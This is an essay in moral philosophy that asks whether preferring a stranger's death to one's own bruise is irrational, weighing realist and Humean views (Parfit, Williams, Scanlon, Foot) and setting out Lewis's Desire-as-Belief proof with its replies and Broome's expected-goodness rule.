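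Parfit uses "bad" in what he calls a reason-involving sense. When he says pain is bad, he means that people have reasons to want not to be in pain. An outcome is impartially best, in this sense, if its features give everyone the strongest impartial reasons to prefer it and to bring it about if they can.

If "far worse" means only that the death destroys much more of what makes a life go well, a Humean can agree, and so can the callous agent. The realist must then explain how that fact gives a reason to someone who is not moved by it. If "far worse" has Parfit's sense, calling the death far worse already implies that there are reasons to prefer the bruise, and a Humean will reject the first premise instead. In both cases, the realist and the Humean disagree about whether a stranger's death can give a reason to someone who cares very little about it.

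The objection requires only that the badness of the death not depend on what the callous agent wants, so the phrase "whatever anyone wants" is stronger than it needs to be. As a review of Parfit's *On What Matters* in The New York Review of Books notes, many contemporary utilitarians identify well-being with the satisfaction of preferences. For them, the badness of the death depends partly on what the stranger wanted, but not on what the callous agent wants.

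Reasons to prefer an outcome also differ from reasons to act. In one of Parfit's cases, a poor woman finds a wallet full of cash and hands it to us. We may have the strongest impartial reasons to look for its rich owner and also to hope that we fail, since we could then give the money back to the poor woman. So the realist can criticise what the callous agent *prefers* without a complete theory of what the agent must do.

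### Reasons for people who do not care

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument against reasons of this kind in his essay *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). A person has an *internal* reason to do something if sound deliberation, starting from what already motivates them, could lead them to do it. Williams counted loyalties and projects as motives, as well as desires. He also let deliberation correct false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin has no reason to drink it. An *external* reason would apply to someone even if such deliberation could not lead them to act on it. Williams thought there were no external reasons.

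Williams argued that a reason must be something a person could act on. Suppose we tell the callous agent that there is decisive reason to accept the bruise. If nothing the agent cares about could lead them to accept it, the supposed reason could never explain their accepting it. Williams suspected that people who insist on such reasons are bluffing, presenting their wish that the other person be moved as a fact that person has missed.

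The callous agent has an internal reason to save the stranger, because the agent would rather nobody died. But the agent lacks a way to reason from that mild concern to preferring the bruise. Vividly imagining the stranger's last hours might lead the agent to that preference, as it would most people, but we can suppose that the agent has done this and still prefers the stranger's death.

Strandberg (2022), in *Neo-Humean rationality and two types of principles*, sets out the wider argument for which Williams is the usual source:

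1. People have a normative reason to do something only if it would be rational for them to want to do it.
2. What it would be rational for people to want varies with the desires they already have.
3. So people's reasons vary with the desires they already have.
4. An objective moral reason would not vary in this way.
5. So there are no objective moral reasons.

Most realists reject the second step. Strandberg puts Enoch and Parfit among those who hold that some basic desires are rational whatever else a person wants, and mentions Scanlon as close to them. He thinks a drawback of their position is that they need one explanation of why it is rational to want the means to one's ends and another of why certain ends are rational.

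Allan Gibbard illustrated the Humean side with an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the facts, reasons flawlessly and has no hidden sympathy that deliberation could reveal. If every reason has to start from what a person already cares about, he has no reason to stop. Street accepts this conclusion in the paper that defends Indy. She adds that actual tyrants are nothing like him, because their wishes conflict, and that everyone else would have excellent reasons to lock him up.

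Both sides agree that Caligula is coherent. Street concludes that he has reason to torture people, while realists conclude that reasons cannot depend on a person's desires in the way she thinks. The callous agent is a better test than Caligula in one respect, because we can easily imagine someone who cares somewhat about strangers and too much about bruises. A mind with a single cruel aim and no others is hard to imagine, and any horror we feel at Caligula may be about the human tyrants he reminds us of.

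Thomas Scanlon replies to Williams in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Williams had described a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive to treat her better. Williams was willing to call him ungrateful, inconsiderate or brutal, but not to say that the man had a reason to change. Scanlon points out that these words already describe a failure to be moved by certain considerations. It is odd to call a man inconsiderate for ignoring his wife's feelings and then deny that her feelings gave him any reason to act differently. Scanlon also appeals to the perspective of someone who does respond. A person who takes the bruise to save a stranger usually thinks that the reason is the stranger's life, not their own concern for it, and that the life would be just as much at stake if they did not care.

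This seems right about how kind people think, but a Humean can accept it as a claim about psychology. People in love don't usually think the person they love matters only because they love that person, yet few people conclude that everyone else has the same reason to care.

David Enoch argues in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that nobody can deliberate sincerely without supposing that there is an answer to find. People wondering what to do with their lives, for example, don't think they are choosing arbitrarily. Enoch thinks this commitment justifies belief in truths about reasons, much as we are justified in believing in electrons because scientific explanations need them. Even if he is right, his argument supports only the claim that some such truths exist. Caligula deliberates about which torture would be worst, but this doesn't commit him to any particular answer about whether to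 prefer a stranger's death to a bruise.

Enoch has another argument, closer to this case, that moral disagreements are not clashes of mere preference. If two friends want to spend the afternoon together, and one prefers tennis and the other a film, they should compromise or take turns. But if one of them wants to let a stranger die to avoid a bruise, the other should not offer to take turns. This counts strongly against anyone who treats the two disputes alike. A Humean can still say that some preferences are about what other people do, and that someone who strongly wants strangers to survive will refuse to bargain over their lives.

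Parfit suspects that some of his opponents don't use the concept of a normative reason. In his lectures, he lists this as one explanation of why people overlook the idea that some outcomes are best for everyone to prefer. If he is right about Williams, Williams and the realists are partly discussing different things. Williams would be describing what could move a person after good deliberation, and the realists would be describing what counts in favour of an act. Williams would reply that he cannot see what it means for something to count in favour of an act if this can be wholly separate from what could move the person.

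### Getting the reason out of desires

The realist's conclusion may not require reasons that are independent of desire. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder tries to derive reasons that everyone has from a Humean starting point. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2019) lists him with Williams and Street among those who think that only present desires give people non-instrumental reasons.

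Schroeder's standard example is a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Ronnie's desire explains why the dancing is a reason for him, but the reason itself is the dancing. Schroeder observes that some acts might promote any desire. Having true beliefs, for example, tends to help with almost any project. If a consideration would be a reason for someone whatever they wanted, then everyone with any desires has that reason, and losing one particular desire does not remove it.

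To apply this to the callous agent, we would need to show that saving the stranger promotes something the agent wants. A living stranger might one day be useful to almost anyone, but might equally get in the way. If so slight a connection is enough for a reason, the agent also has reasons to let the stranger die. Schroeder accepts that it takes very little to have a reason. He says people even have a reason to eat their cars, because cars contain plenty of iron, though this reason is far too weak to notice. He also denies that a reason's weight depends on the strength of the desire behind it, so he can say that a reason to save a life is weighty even for someone who barely cares. But then his account of weight has to show that the life outweighs the bruise, and the link with desires contributes very little to showing this.

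Strandberg starts from rationality and tries to block the argument against objective moral reasons at its second step. He says that people have confused a rational principle with the process of deliberating by it. The principle explains why it is rational for someone to want something, while deliberation is only how the person might come to want it. The principle of taking the means to one's ends makes it rational for anyone who wants an end to want the necessary means, and anyone who wants the end and deliberates correctly will come to want them. But another principle could make a desire rational for everyone, even though only people who already have certain desires would acquire it by deliberating.

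Strandberg's example is a principle he calls "treat similar cases alike". Suppose a patient wants to avoid pain and can do so only with a certain medical treatment. Rationality requires her to want the treatment, just as it requires a bystander to want the means to their own ends. Strandberg argues that there is no rationally relevant difference between the patient's desire and the bystander's. It would therefore be coherent for the bystander to want to help the patient get the treatment, whatever the bystander happens to want.

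A consistent egoist will say that they already treat similar cases alike, since they think each person should pursue their own ends. The principle about means and ends is relative to the agent in the same way. Strandberg answers that the separateness of two people cannot matter from the standpoint of rationality as such, but the egoist disputes that. Shemmer demands that other subjectivists justify any principle of rationality they use by what agents care about, rather than stipulate it, because such a principle is itself normative. The same demand applies here, and an agent who cares little about strangers is unlikely to find such a justification.

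Even if Strandberg's principle is correct, the callous agent may satisfy it. The principle makes it rational to have *a* desire to help the stranger live, and the agent has one, about a tenth as strong as the aversion to the bruise. Strandberg allows that such a desire may be very weak, or even silenced, when helping would frustrate something essential to the helper. A bruise hardly does that, but he deliberately makes no claim about how to compare one person's desires with another's. He also leaves open whether someone who lacks the desire is irrational, and suggests in a note that they may not be. His paper therefore shows at most that a Humean theory of rationality can allow for objective moral reasons, not that preferring the stranger's death to a bruise is irrational.

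### A leg, a bruise and a life

Realists disagree about whether the stranger's death gives *decisive* reason to prefer the bruise. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it an objective truth about what people ought to do that each person's good matters equally from an impartial standpoint. But he also thought it undeniable that the distinction between people is real and fundamental, which makes it reasonable for each person to be specially concerned with their own life. In his view, when morality and self-interest conflict, people have reason to follow either, and no rational way to decide between them. Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason and regarded it as the deepest problem in ethics.

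On Sidgwick's view, the callous agent has a reason to save the stranger whether or not they care, as a realist would expect. But the agent also has a reason to avoid the bruise, and nothing determines which reason is stronger. So although Sidgwick accepts that the death is far worse, he denies that everyone has decisive reason to prefer the bruise.

Parfit (2016) revises this in *Conflicting reasons*, his last paper on the subject. He says in the abstract that there are truths, though imprecise ones, about the relative strength of the two kinds of reason. Impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones. But people often have sufficient reason to do what is better for themselves and worse overall, and sometimes even to act wrongly. A reason is *sufficient* when no stronger reason opposes it, so a person can have sufficient reason for each of two incompatible acts.

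Parfit's 2002 lectures contain a case much like the callous agent's, except that the agent stands to lose more. You and a stranger called Black are trapped in slowly collapsing wreckage after an earthquake, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. If the choice were yours, he thinks you could rationally choose either. Keeping your leg would be much better for you, but you could regard Black's well-being as mattering as much as your own, and dying is much worse than losing a leg. He thinks Black, however, could not rationally choose to die so that you could keep your leg, if she is young and can expect a good life.

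Parfit concludes that the rescuers ought to save Black's life rather than your leg, because that is the only act to which you and Black could both rationally consent. You could still rationally choose that they save your leg. That preference does not go against decisive reasons, even though acting on it would be wrong.

The case doesn't settle how small the cost must be before the stranger's life decisively outweighs it. *Sufficient Reasons to Act Wrongly* quotes Parfit's statement in *On What Matters* that we "often" have sufficient reasons to act either way, and his admission that different versions of his view conflict about when we do not. A verdict on the bruise therefore has to rest on his general claim that many self-interested reasons are decisively outweighed. Wanting to avoid a bruise that fades in a week, when the alternative is somebody's death, seems as clear an example of such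 a reason as any. Applying the claim this way is an inference, but Parfit's view would have little point as an alternative to Sidgwick's if even this reason were not decisively outweighed.

If the inference is right, Parfit's view requires everyone who knows the facts to rank a bruise above a stranger's death in their utility function, but allows them to rank the loss of a leg above or below that death. For some injuries in between, perhaps a badly broken arm, there may be no precise answer about which rankings are allowed.

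A limit on the *order* of the outcomes would also rule out too little. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to nobody being hurt, 0.0001 to the bruise and 0 to the stranger's death. This agent prefers the bruise to the death, as the realist requires. But a gamble with probability *r* of the death, and no harm otherwise, has expected utility 1 − *r*, so the agent will take the gamble rather than the bruise whenever *r* is below 0.9999. Someone who would accept a 99% risk of a stranger's death to avoid a bruise is about as callous as someone who would accept the certainty. The realist therefore needs a claim about *how much* more everyone should mind the death. If the truths about the strength of reasons are imprecise, this claim will give only a rough range. Accepting a one-in-a-million risk may be perfectly reasonable and accepting a 99% risk plainly unreasonable, with no exact point at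 which the risk becomes too high.

### From mistaken to irrational

Suppose everyone has decisive reason to prefer the bruise. Hume would still object to calling the callous agent's preference a mistake, since a preference cannot be false. But attitudes can fail in other ways. A woman may know that the spider in her bath is harmless and still be terrified of it. Her fear fits the spider poorly, even though she believes nothing false about it. Realists can say that the callous agent's preference fits the two outcomes just as poorly.

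Fear suits this argument because everyone agrees that fear is appropriate to danger. If preferring one thing to another were appropriate only when the first was better, the callous agent's preference would be a mistake in the same way as fear of something harmless. A Humean will deny that preferences have any such standard. But someone who accepts that there is decisive reason to prefer the bruise has already accepted a standard for preferences, which is all the realist needs at this stage.

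People who agree about the reasons disagree about whether the mistake is also a failure of *rationality*. Parfit thinks it is when the person knows the facts, as the Tuesday man did. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, likewise treats "ought" and "rational" as interchangeable once a person has all the relevant facts. The callous agent has them, so on Parfit's view it is irrational for him to ignore decisive reasons.

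Broome thinks rationality is about how a person's attitudes fit together. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he denies that being rational is the same as responding correctly to reasons. One of his arguments is that two people whose minds are exactly alike must be equally rational, even if one is about to eat contaminated fish and so has a reason the other lacks. This argument is not enough against Parfit, who has already excluded cases of ignorance. But on Broome's account, someone who knows all the facts can also fail to see what they count in favour of without being irrational, as long as their beliefs, intentions and preferences cohere.

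Scanlon's case is more telling, because he believes in the same sort of reasons as Parfit. He reserves "irrational" for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgements about reasons, such as someone who believes there is conclusive reason to go to the dentist and still doesn't intend to go. Failing to see a reason is a different fault, and may be a worse one, but it involves no such conflict.

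The callous agent could be either of two characters. One says, "I see no strong reason to prefer the bruise." The other says, "I know that I have decisive reason to prefer the bruise, but I don't prefer it." Both have the same utility function. Parfit considers both irrational, while Scanlon considers only the second irrational and thinks the first is mistaken about reasons. The axioms concern preferences among lotteries, not beliefs about reasons, so they don't distinguish the two. Whether someone like the second character must be irrational depends on how beliefs about what is good bear on preference, a question that David Lewis's much-discussed proof addresses.

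Part of this dispute, like the one about the Tuesday man, is over what "rational" means. Alex Worsnip argues in *Fitting Things Together* (2021) that coherence and responsiveness to reasons are two distinct kinds of rationality, and that neither reduces to the other. This distinction seems the best way to describe the callous agent, who is coherent but, if the realist is right about reasons, not responsive to them.

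### Wrong without being irrational

Some philosophers are confident that the callous agent's preference is vicious but doubt that the agent has any reason to change it. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot compares morality with etiquette. The rules of etiquette apply even to people who don't care about them. Someone who fails to answer a third-person invitation in the third person is being rude, even if they find the custom silly. But nobody thinks the rule gives such a person a reason to obey. Foot asks why moral rules should be different, and finds no good answer. Someone who rejects morality, she says, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She adds that such a person need not be irrational either, since in her view people act irrationally when they in some way defeat their own purposes.

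Foot did not think this made morality fragile. She suggested that people might do better to see themselves as volunteers in the fight against cruelty than as conscripts. The callous agent has declined to volunteer, but can still be a villain. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot gave up this view of reasons and treated responding to other people's needs as part of practical rationality. Her earlier argument is still the most famous defence of the rational villain, and her change of mind does not refute it.

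John Rawls reached a similar position from a theory of justice. As Parfit explains, Rawls thought it rational for people to do whatever would best achieve what they most want after informed deliberation. Rawls therefore allowed that we could not honestly recommend justice as a virtue to people who benefit from injustice and care nothing for morality, though he still thought they were acting unjustly. Parfit objects to the theory of reasons behind this, but not to separating wrongness from irrationality. When he discusses Kant's test for wrongness, he says that even if it is irrational to benefit oneself by imposing great burdens on others, that is irrelevant. He takes Kant to mean that acts can be wrong even though it may be rational to do them.

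In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink defends moral realism but allows that an amoralist can be rational. The amoralist understands that an act is wrong and asks why that should matter to them. Brink takes this question seriously and objects to philosophers who dismiss the amoralist as confused on the grounds that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved to avoid it. He holds that moral facts do not guarantee that everyone has reason to act on them. Whether someone does depends on what morality requires, the right theory of rationality and facts about that person's life. A realist of this kind can accept that the death is far worse and condemn the callous agent morally without calling the agent irrational.

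One can also condemn the preference without being a realist. Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe independent moral facts. Yet the expressivist Simon Blackburn denies that callousness is wrong only because people disapprove of it. He says that kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, and he would disapprove of it even in a world where everybody approved. An expressivist can therefore say, like a realist, that the callous agent's preference would be wrong whatever anyone thought, but gives a different account of what a person is doing in saying so.

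Blackburn sees no need to add that the agent has broken a rule of reason, because "callous" is a more precise criticism than "irrational". Gibbard, also an expressivist, treats judgements about reasons in the same way. To judge that everyone has decisive reason to prefer the bruise is, roughly, to decide to prefer it in every position one might occupy, including the callous agent's. A person could then assert all three premises of the objection without accepting moral realism. Realists object that, on this view, the callous agent's error consists in disagreeing with us. The expressivist answers that we regard people as mistaken when they disagree with us about anything we firmly hold, and that realists must also judge from their own views.

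### What could count as evidence?

Most people feel certain that a stranger's life outweighs a bruise. The realist takes this certainty as evidence of a truth about reasons. Carlsmith, in an essay on why people who reject objective moral truth should do ethics, asks why anyone would treat intuitions as such evidence. Scientists fit curves to data because an independent world produced the data. If no independent facts about reasons shape people's intuitions, a principle that fits those intuitions describes only the people who have them.

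Sidgwick is a difficult authority for the realist to cite here. He held that moral knowledge must rest ultimately on intuition, according to the London Review of Books review of Parfit's *On What Matters*. He examined his own intuitions with unusual care and found that concern for oneself seemed as reasonable as concern for everyone. The realist can reply that Sidgwick was thinking about large sacrifices, and that his dualism looks much less plausible when the sacrifice is a bruise. This reply is probably right, but it relies on another intuition.

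One might look for agreement that doesn't depend on the desires people start with. According to Strandberg, Michael Smith holds that if there are any normative reasons at all, fully informed people who deliberated correctly would converge on the same desires about what to do. Nobody can test this prediction, but if an ideally coherent Caligula is possible, information and coherence alone would not lead him to share the others' desires. A defender of convergence must either show that he is less coherent than he looks or add concern for others to the definition of correct deliberation, which would settle the question by stipulation.

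Evolution might help us tell which intuitions to trust. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*, use it to resolve Sidgwick's dualism. Natural selection easily explains why people feel justified in favouring themselves and their relatives, whether or not they are. It doesn't so easily explain the thought that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since ancestors who acted on that thought would have left fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that the impartial intuition is more likely to come from reasoning and deserves more trust.

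If this argument works, it favours saving the stranger over avoiding the bruise. But the impartial intuition is that everyone's good matters equally, and people needed some idea of what is good before they could extend it to strangers. Natural selection would have produced the conviction that death and pain are bad whether or not it was true. Street would add that her evolutionary argument threatens all evaluative beliefs, so it can't discredit only the selfish ones.

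Another argument for objective reasons starts from belief. If all reasons depended on what people want, someone with no interest in the moon would have no reason to accept the evidence that it is made of rock. Most people think the evidence is a reason for anyone who considers the question. So some reasons seem not to depend on desires, and admitting those makes objective reasons for preferences less strange, though it does not show that any exist. A Humean can answer that preferences, unlike beliefs, which are supposed to be true, are not supposed to match anything.

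Ordinary behaviour also complicates the appeal to intuition. Carlsmith lists three claims that many people find plausible: it is impermissible to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit, it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. These claims can't all be true. The first describes a choice like the callous agent's, with a suit in place of the bruise. If a small loss to oneself can never outweigh a stranger's life, most people who can afford expensive suits act against decisive reasons whenever they buy one.

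Realists can accept that conclusion, as Singer famously does, or say that distance and uncertainty weaken the reasons. But they can't easily say that everyone already agrees with them. The intuition is very strong when the stranger is dying in front of us and much weaker when the stranger is far away, though the death is just as bad. A Humean would expect this if the intuition came from sympathy, which is stronger when the victim is near. A realist can reply that people see some reasons more clearly when the victim is nearby, just as they see most things more clearly up close.

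## Must a rational person want what they believe to be good?

Suppose someone fully convinces the callous agent that the stranger's death would be worse than the bruise, but the agent still prefers the death when given the same choice again. The agent's preference now seems to clash with the agent's own belief, and even a philosopher who reserves "irrational" for clashes within a person's mind may want to use the word here. Unlike the realist's objection, this criticism doesn't depend on there being reasons that apply even to people who don't care.

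The axioms of decision theory don't prohibit such a clash, so prohibiting it would require a further rule connecting preferences with beliefs about what is good. The philosopher David Lewis stated a simple and exact rule of this kind, then tried to prove that no rational person could follow it.

### Warm and cold desires

In *Desire as belief* (1988), Lewis defends the Humean theory of motivation, on which only desires move people to act, while beliefs guide them toward what they desire. He imagines that you are voting on which of two candidates your philosophy department should hire. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe the appointment would be good, all things considered. A belief about what is good seems to have moved you against your desires.

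Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others are cold. If you are voting on whom to hire and would enjoy having Neiss as a colleague, your desire to hire Neiss is warm. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold. It comes with no such feeling, but it is still a desire, and it explains your vote. On this view, the callous agent can believe that the death is worse and lack the cold desire to avoid what is worse.

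Lewis's opponent denies that a rational person could lack it. Lewis put the opponent's view into a formula, which he called Desire as Belief:

V(A) = P(A is good).

Here A is any proposition, such as "Meane gets the job". V(A) is its desirability, or how much the person wants it to be true. P is the person's credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 70% sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job must want it to degree 0.7. Lewis simplifies by treating goodness as all or nothing and measuring desirability from 0 to 1. He also assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition whatever the person learns.

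Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that the rule is interesting only as a claim about rational people. We don't need a proof to show that ordinary people want many things they believe to be bad.

### How news changes beliefs and desires

Lewis worked within Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns values to propositions. If S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one must hold, Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of A is

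V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × V(A and S₂) + …

P(S₁ | A) means the probability of S₁ given A. Suppose the callous agent is considering a shortcut across a building site. Given that the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that nobody gets hurt, a 30% chance that a falling plank kills a stranger and a 20% chance that the agent gets a bruise. The agent's utilities for these outcomes are 1, 0.9 and 0, so the shortcut has a desirability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.77. Because the weights are probabilities given A, people often call this number A's news value, meaning how welcome it would be to learn that A is true.

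The other ingredient is conditionalisation, a rule for changing one's mind. A person who conditionalises on evidence E gives every proposition X a new credence equal to the old P(X | E), which is P(X and E) divided by P(E). This eliminates the possibilities that E excludes and scales up the rest in proportion. If you learn that a fair die has landed on an even number, your credence in a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and so do your credences in a two and a four. Most decision theorists who represent beliefs by probabilities accept this rule for evidence learned with certainty.

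### Lewis's proof

Lewis's 1988 paper used a more complicated updating rule for uncertain evidence. He later thought this needlessly difficult, and *Desire as belief II* (1996) contains a simpler proof:

1. A rational person satisfies Desire as Belief, so V(A) = P(A is good).
2. The person now learns that A is true. Their credence that A is good becomes P(A is good | A). Since they are still rational, the new desirability of A must equal this new credence.
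3. Learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Jeffrey's formula already weights each possibility by its probability given A, and conditionalising on A makes no difference to those weights.
4. So P(A is good | A) = P(A is good). In other words, A and "A is good" are probabilistically independent, and learning the first never makes the second more or less likely.
5. This must be true of every credence a rational person could have, including any they could reach by learning something. But learning something can destroy independence.

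A numerical example illustrates the last step. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Meane got the job and, independently, a 50% chance that this would be good. A colleague who knows everything then says, "If they didn't choose Meane, they should have." Taken as evidence, the remark means that Meane got the job, or that it would have been good if Meane had, or both.

| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
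|---|---|---|
| Meane got the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane got the job, and that isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane didn't, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane didn't, and it wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Your credence that Meane got the job is now 2/3, and so is your credence that the appointment would be good. Your credence in both together is 1/3, but it would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, if the two were still independent. So your original credences were consistent with Desire as Belief, but updating them in the standard way on one ordinary piece of evidence made them inconsistent with it.

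In the same example, belief and desire differ. Jeffrey's formula calculates how much you want Meane to have the job from only the possibilities in which Meane has it. The colleague's remark left both of those possibilities open and equally likely, so your desire stays at 1/2. But your credence that the appointment would be good has risen to 2/3.

Loosening the formula doesn't help much. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, observe that belief and desire can differ greatly in either direction, so a rule that they must be roughly equal, or proportional, fails too. The proof doesn't apply to people who are already certain whether A is true or whether A is good, since independence then holds automatically.

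### Is learning A really neutral?

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, present the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true: that desire for A always equals the belief that A is desirable, that learning A never changes the desire for A, and that A is sometimes correlated with its own desirability. A Humean rejects the first claim. Bradley and List think Lewis's opponent can reject either of the other two.

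They describe a possible world as a pair, with all the physical facts in one half and all the facts about value in the other. If a person's credence in each world is the product of their credences in the two halves, learning a physical fact never changes their purely evaluative beliefs. Desire as Belief then remains consistent for suitably restricted propositions. The colleague's remark mixes information about the appointment with information about its value, so it is not a physical fact. The construction shows that the rule is consistent in some interesting cases. But people hear remarks like the colleague's all the time, and a rule for rational people should apply to those who believe them.

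For those cases, Bradley and List reject the claim that learning A does not change the desire. After the remark, hearing that Meane got the job would lower your credence that the appointment was good from 2/3 to 1/2, so they think it unsurprising if your evaluation changes too. They conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

Lewis replies that the desire for A could change only if the value of some complete possibility changed, and a complete possibility already includes a hypothesis about what is good. He imagines a possibility in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain forever. He has to call this possibility good, although he gives it almost no credence. His opinions about what is actually good affect how likely he thinks such a possibility is, but not how he values it.

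Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a possibility complete enough for this purpose would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and that someone who believes in facts about value needn't accept such self-referential claims. They also object to step 3 because, on Jeffrey's scale, learning A changes A's desirability. Jeffrey gave a tautology, such as "either it will rain or it won't", a constant desirability of zero, because it is never news. By his formula, the desirabilities of A and not-A, weighted by their probabilities, must then average to zero. Suppose surviving the day is always 100 units better for you than dying. If you think survival is 50% likely, the news that you will survive has a desirability of 50. If you think it is 99% likely, the news has a desirability of 1, and once you are certain, it has a desirability of zero.

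This is correct as an account of news value, but Jeffrey seems to have been undecided. According to Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies Lewis's assumption. Bradley and Stefánsson also say that the person's ranking of possible worlds need not change when the numbers do. But if only the zero point has moved, it is hard to see how that could reconcile a person's desires with their beliefs about value, unless those beliefs are about something that moves with the zero point, as Bradley and Stefánsson end up proposing.

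### Changing the belief or the decision theory

Huw Price had suggested a different repair in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), soon after Lewis's first paper. He makes the belief conditional, so that the desirability of A equals P(A is good | A). This no longer requires A and its goodness to be independent. In the example, the conditional credence is 1/2 both before and after the colleague's remark, as is the desire. The drawback is that you are 2/3 sure that the appointment would be good but want it only to degree 1/2. A belief about goodness still determines the desire, but that belief is now conditional on A.

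*Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (Campbell 2017) reconstructs another of Lewis's complaints, that Price's rule amounts to a view Lewis called Desire by Necessity. On this view, the desirability of A is the probability, given A, that something objectively good happens. All rational people with the same starting beliefs and the same evidence would then want the same things. Lewis didn't try to refute this view, but said it was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Campbell replies that people could measure outcomes by different standards of goodness, and so could want different things even with the same evidence.

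Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof begs the question. If Desire as Belief is true, the credence that A is good must always equal the conditional credence that something good happens given A. Campbell concludes that it was a mistake to draw A and "A is good" as separate regions of a diagram and let one grow without the other. But an opponent of Desire as Belief is entitled to treat them this way. If "A is good" is an ordinary proposition, a person can learn that either it or A is true, and the figures in the table follow. Campbell admits that if Lewis's earlier work on conditionals is correct, no proposition could have a probability that behaves as Desire as Belief requires.

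Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's result but deny that "A is good" must express the same proposition throughout. On the simplest subjectivist theory, when you say "A is good" you mean that you approve of A, so which proposition the sentence expresses depends on your state of mind. The colleague's remark may then change which proposition that is, so that your new credence in "A is good" matches your desire. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because for almost any degree of desire one can find some proposition with a matching probability, but that proposition need not be about what is good.

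Hájek and Pettit answer that evaluative words do shift in this way on several serious theories of ethics, and that we can use these theories to work out which proposition to look for. This raises a familiar difficulty about disagreement. If the callous agent says that the death isn't worse and a critic says that it is, each has reported an attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that speakers who assume their minds work alike can treat such a difference as a sign that somebody has gone wrong. The critic can't rely on that assumption here, because the callous agent's mind may not work like the critic's.

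A moral realist could more easily accept a link between desires and beliefs about what is right than one between desires and beliefs about what is good. Many philosophers think that the right act is the one with the best expected results given the agent's own evidence. On this view, what is right changes as the evidence changes, even if what is good never does.

*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997) points to causal decision theory as a way out. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by how likely an act is to bring them about, whereas Jeffrey's formula also counts what the act is a sign of. Going to the doctor, for example, is a sign of illness but doesn't cause it. Suppose you think it 10% likely that you are ill. Causal decision theory uses that 10% to value a visit to the doctor. If you learn that you will go, you may raise the figure to 60%, which changes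 the visit's value. So learning A can change the value of A, and step 3 fails.

Lewis was a causal decision theorist about which acts to choose, but he thought Jeffrey's formula was the right measure of what people want to be true. Causal decision theory also seems unlikely to avoid Lewis's argument in general. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that it gives the same weights as Jeffrey's theory for people who are already certain about what depends causally on what, so Lewis's argument still applies to them. Williams thinks one formulation of causal decision theory does block the proof, but he finds it objectionable for other reasons. He would rather question whether a rational person can update on any proposition and still keep their desires matched to their judgements about goodness.

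### Degrees of goodness

Desire as Belief also has a simpler fault, which doesn't depend on the proof. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann survived, so by the rule you must want this to a degree close to 1. But you want both friends to survive about twice as much as you want Ann alone to survive, so your credence that it would be good if both survived would have to be close to 2, and a credence can't exceed 1. With six friends in the water, you could be no more than about 1/6 confident that saving any one of them would be good.

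The fault also matters for the callous agent. Someone who is certain that neither a bruise nor a death is good must give both a desirability of 0, and so be indifferent between them. An all-or-nothing notion of goodness leaves no way to express the belief that the death is worse.

In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), Broome offered a replacement that allows degrees. He says a rational person wants A to the extent of its *expected* goodness, which is the sum of the world's possible levels of goodness, each multiplied by its probability given A. This is Jeffrey's formula with goodness in place of the value of each possible world, so it is consistent with decision theory.

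The replacement can be demanding. Suppose the callous agent rates a world where nobody is hurt at 100 and a world with the bruise at 99. The agent is 99% confident that strangers hardly matter, which would put the world with the death at 99.5, and 1% confident that they matter a great deal, which would put it at 0. If the two moral views can share a scale, the death has an expected goodness of 0.99 × 99.5, or about 98.5, which is less than 99. So an agent who gives the realist's view even a 1% chance should prefer the bruise.

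But Broome meant the rule for Humeans as well. He thought they could accept it while holding that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. So the rule can count against the callous agent's preference only if goodness is independent of what that agent wants.

Broome's rule also falls short of what Lewis's opponent wanted, because it ties desires only to beliefs about how good the world would be as a whole. Williams remarks that it is natural to want other beliefs to motivate too, such as the belief that giving this money to charity is good. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's rule and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases, so anyone who adopts the rule must give up one of the other conditions.

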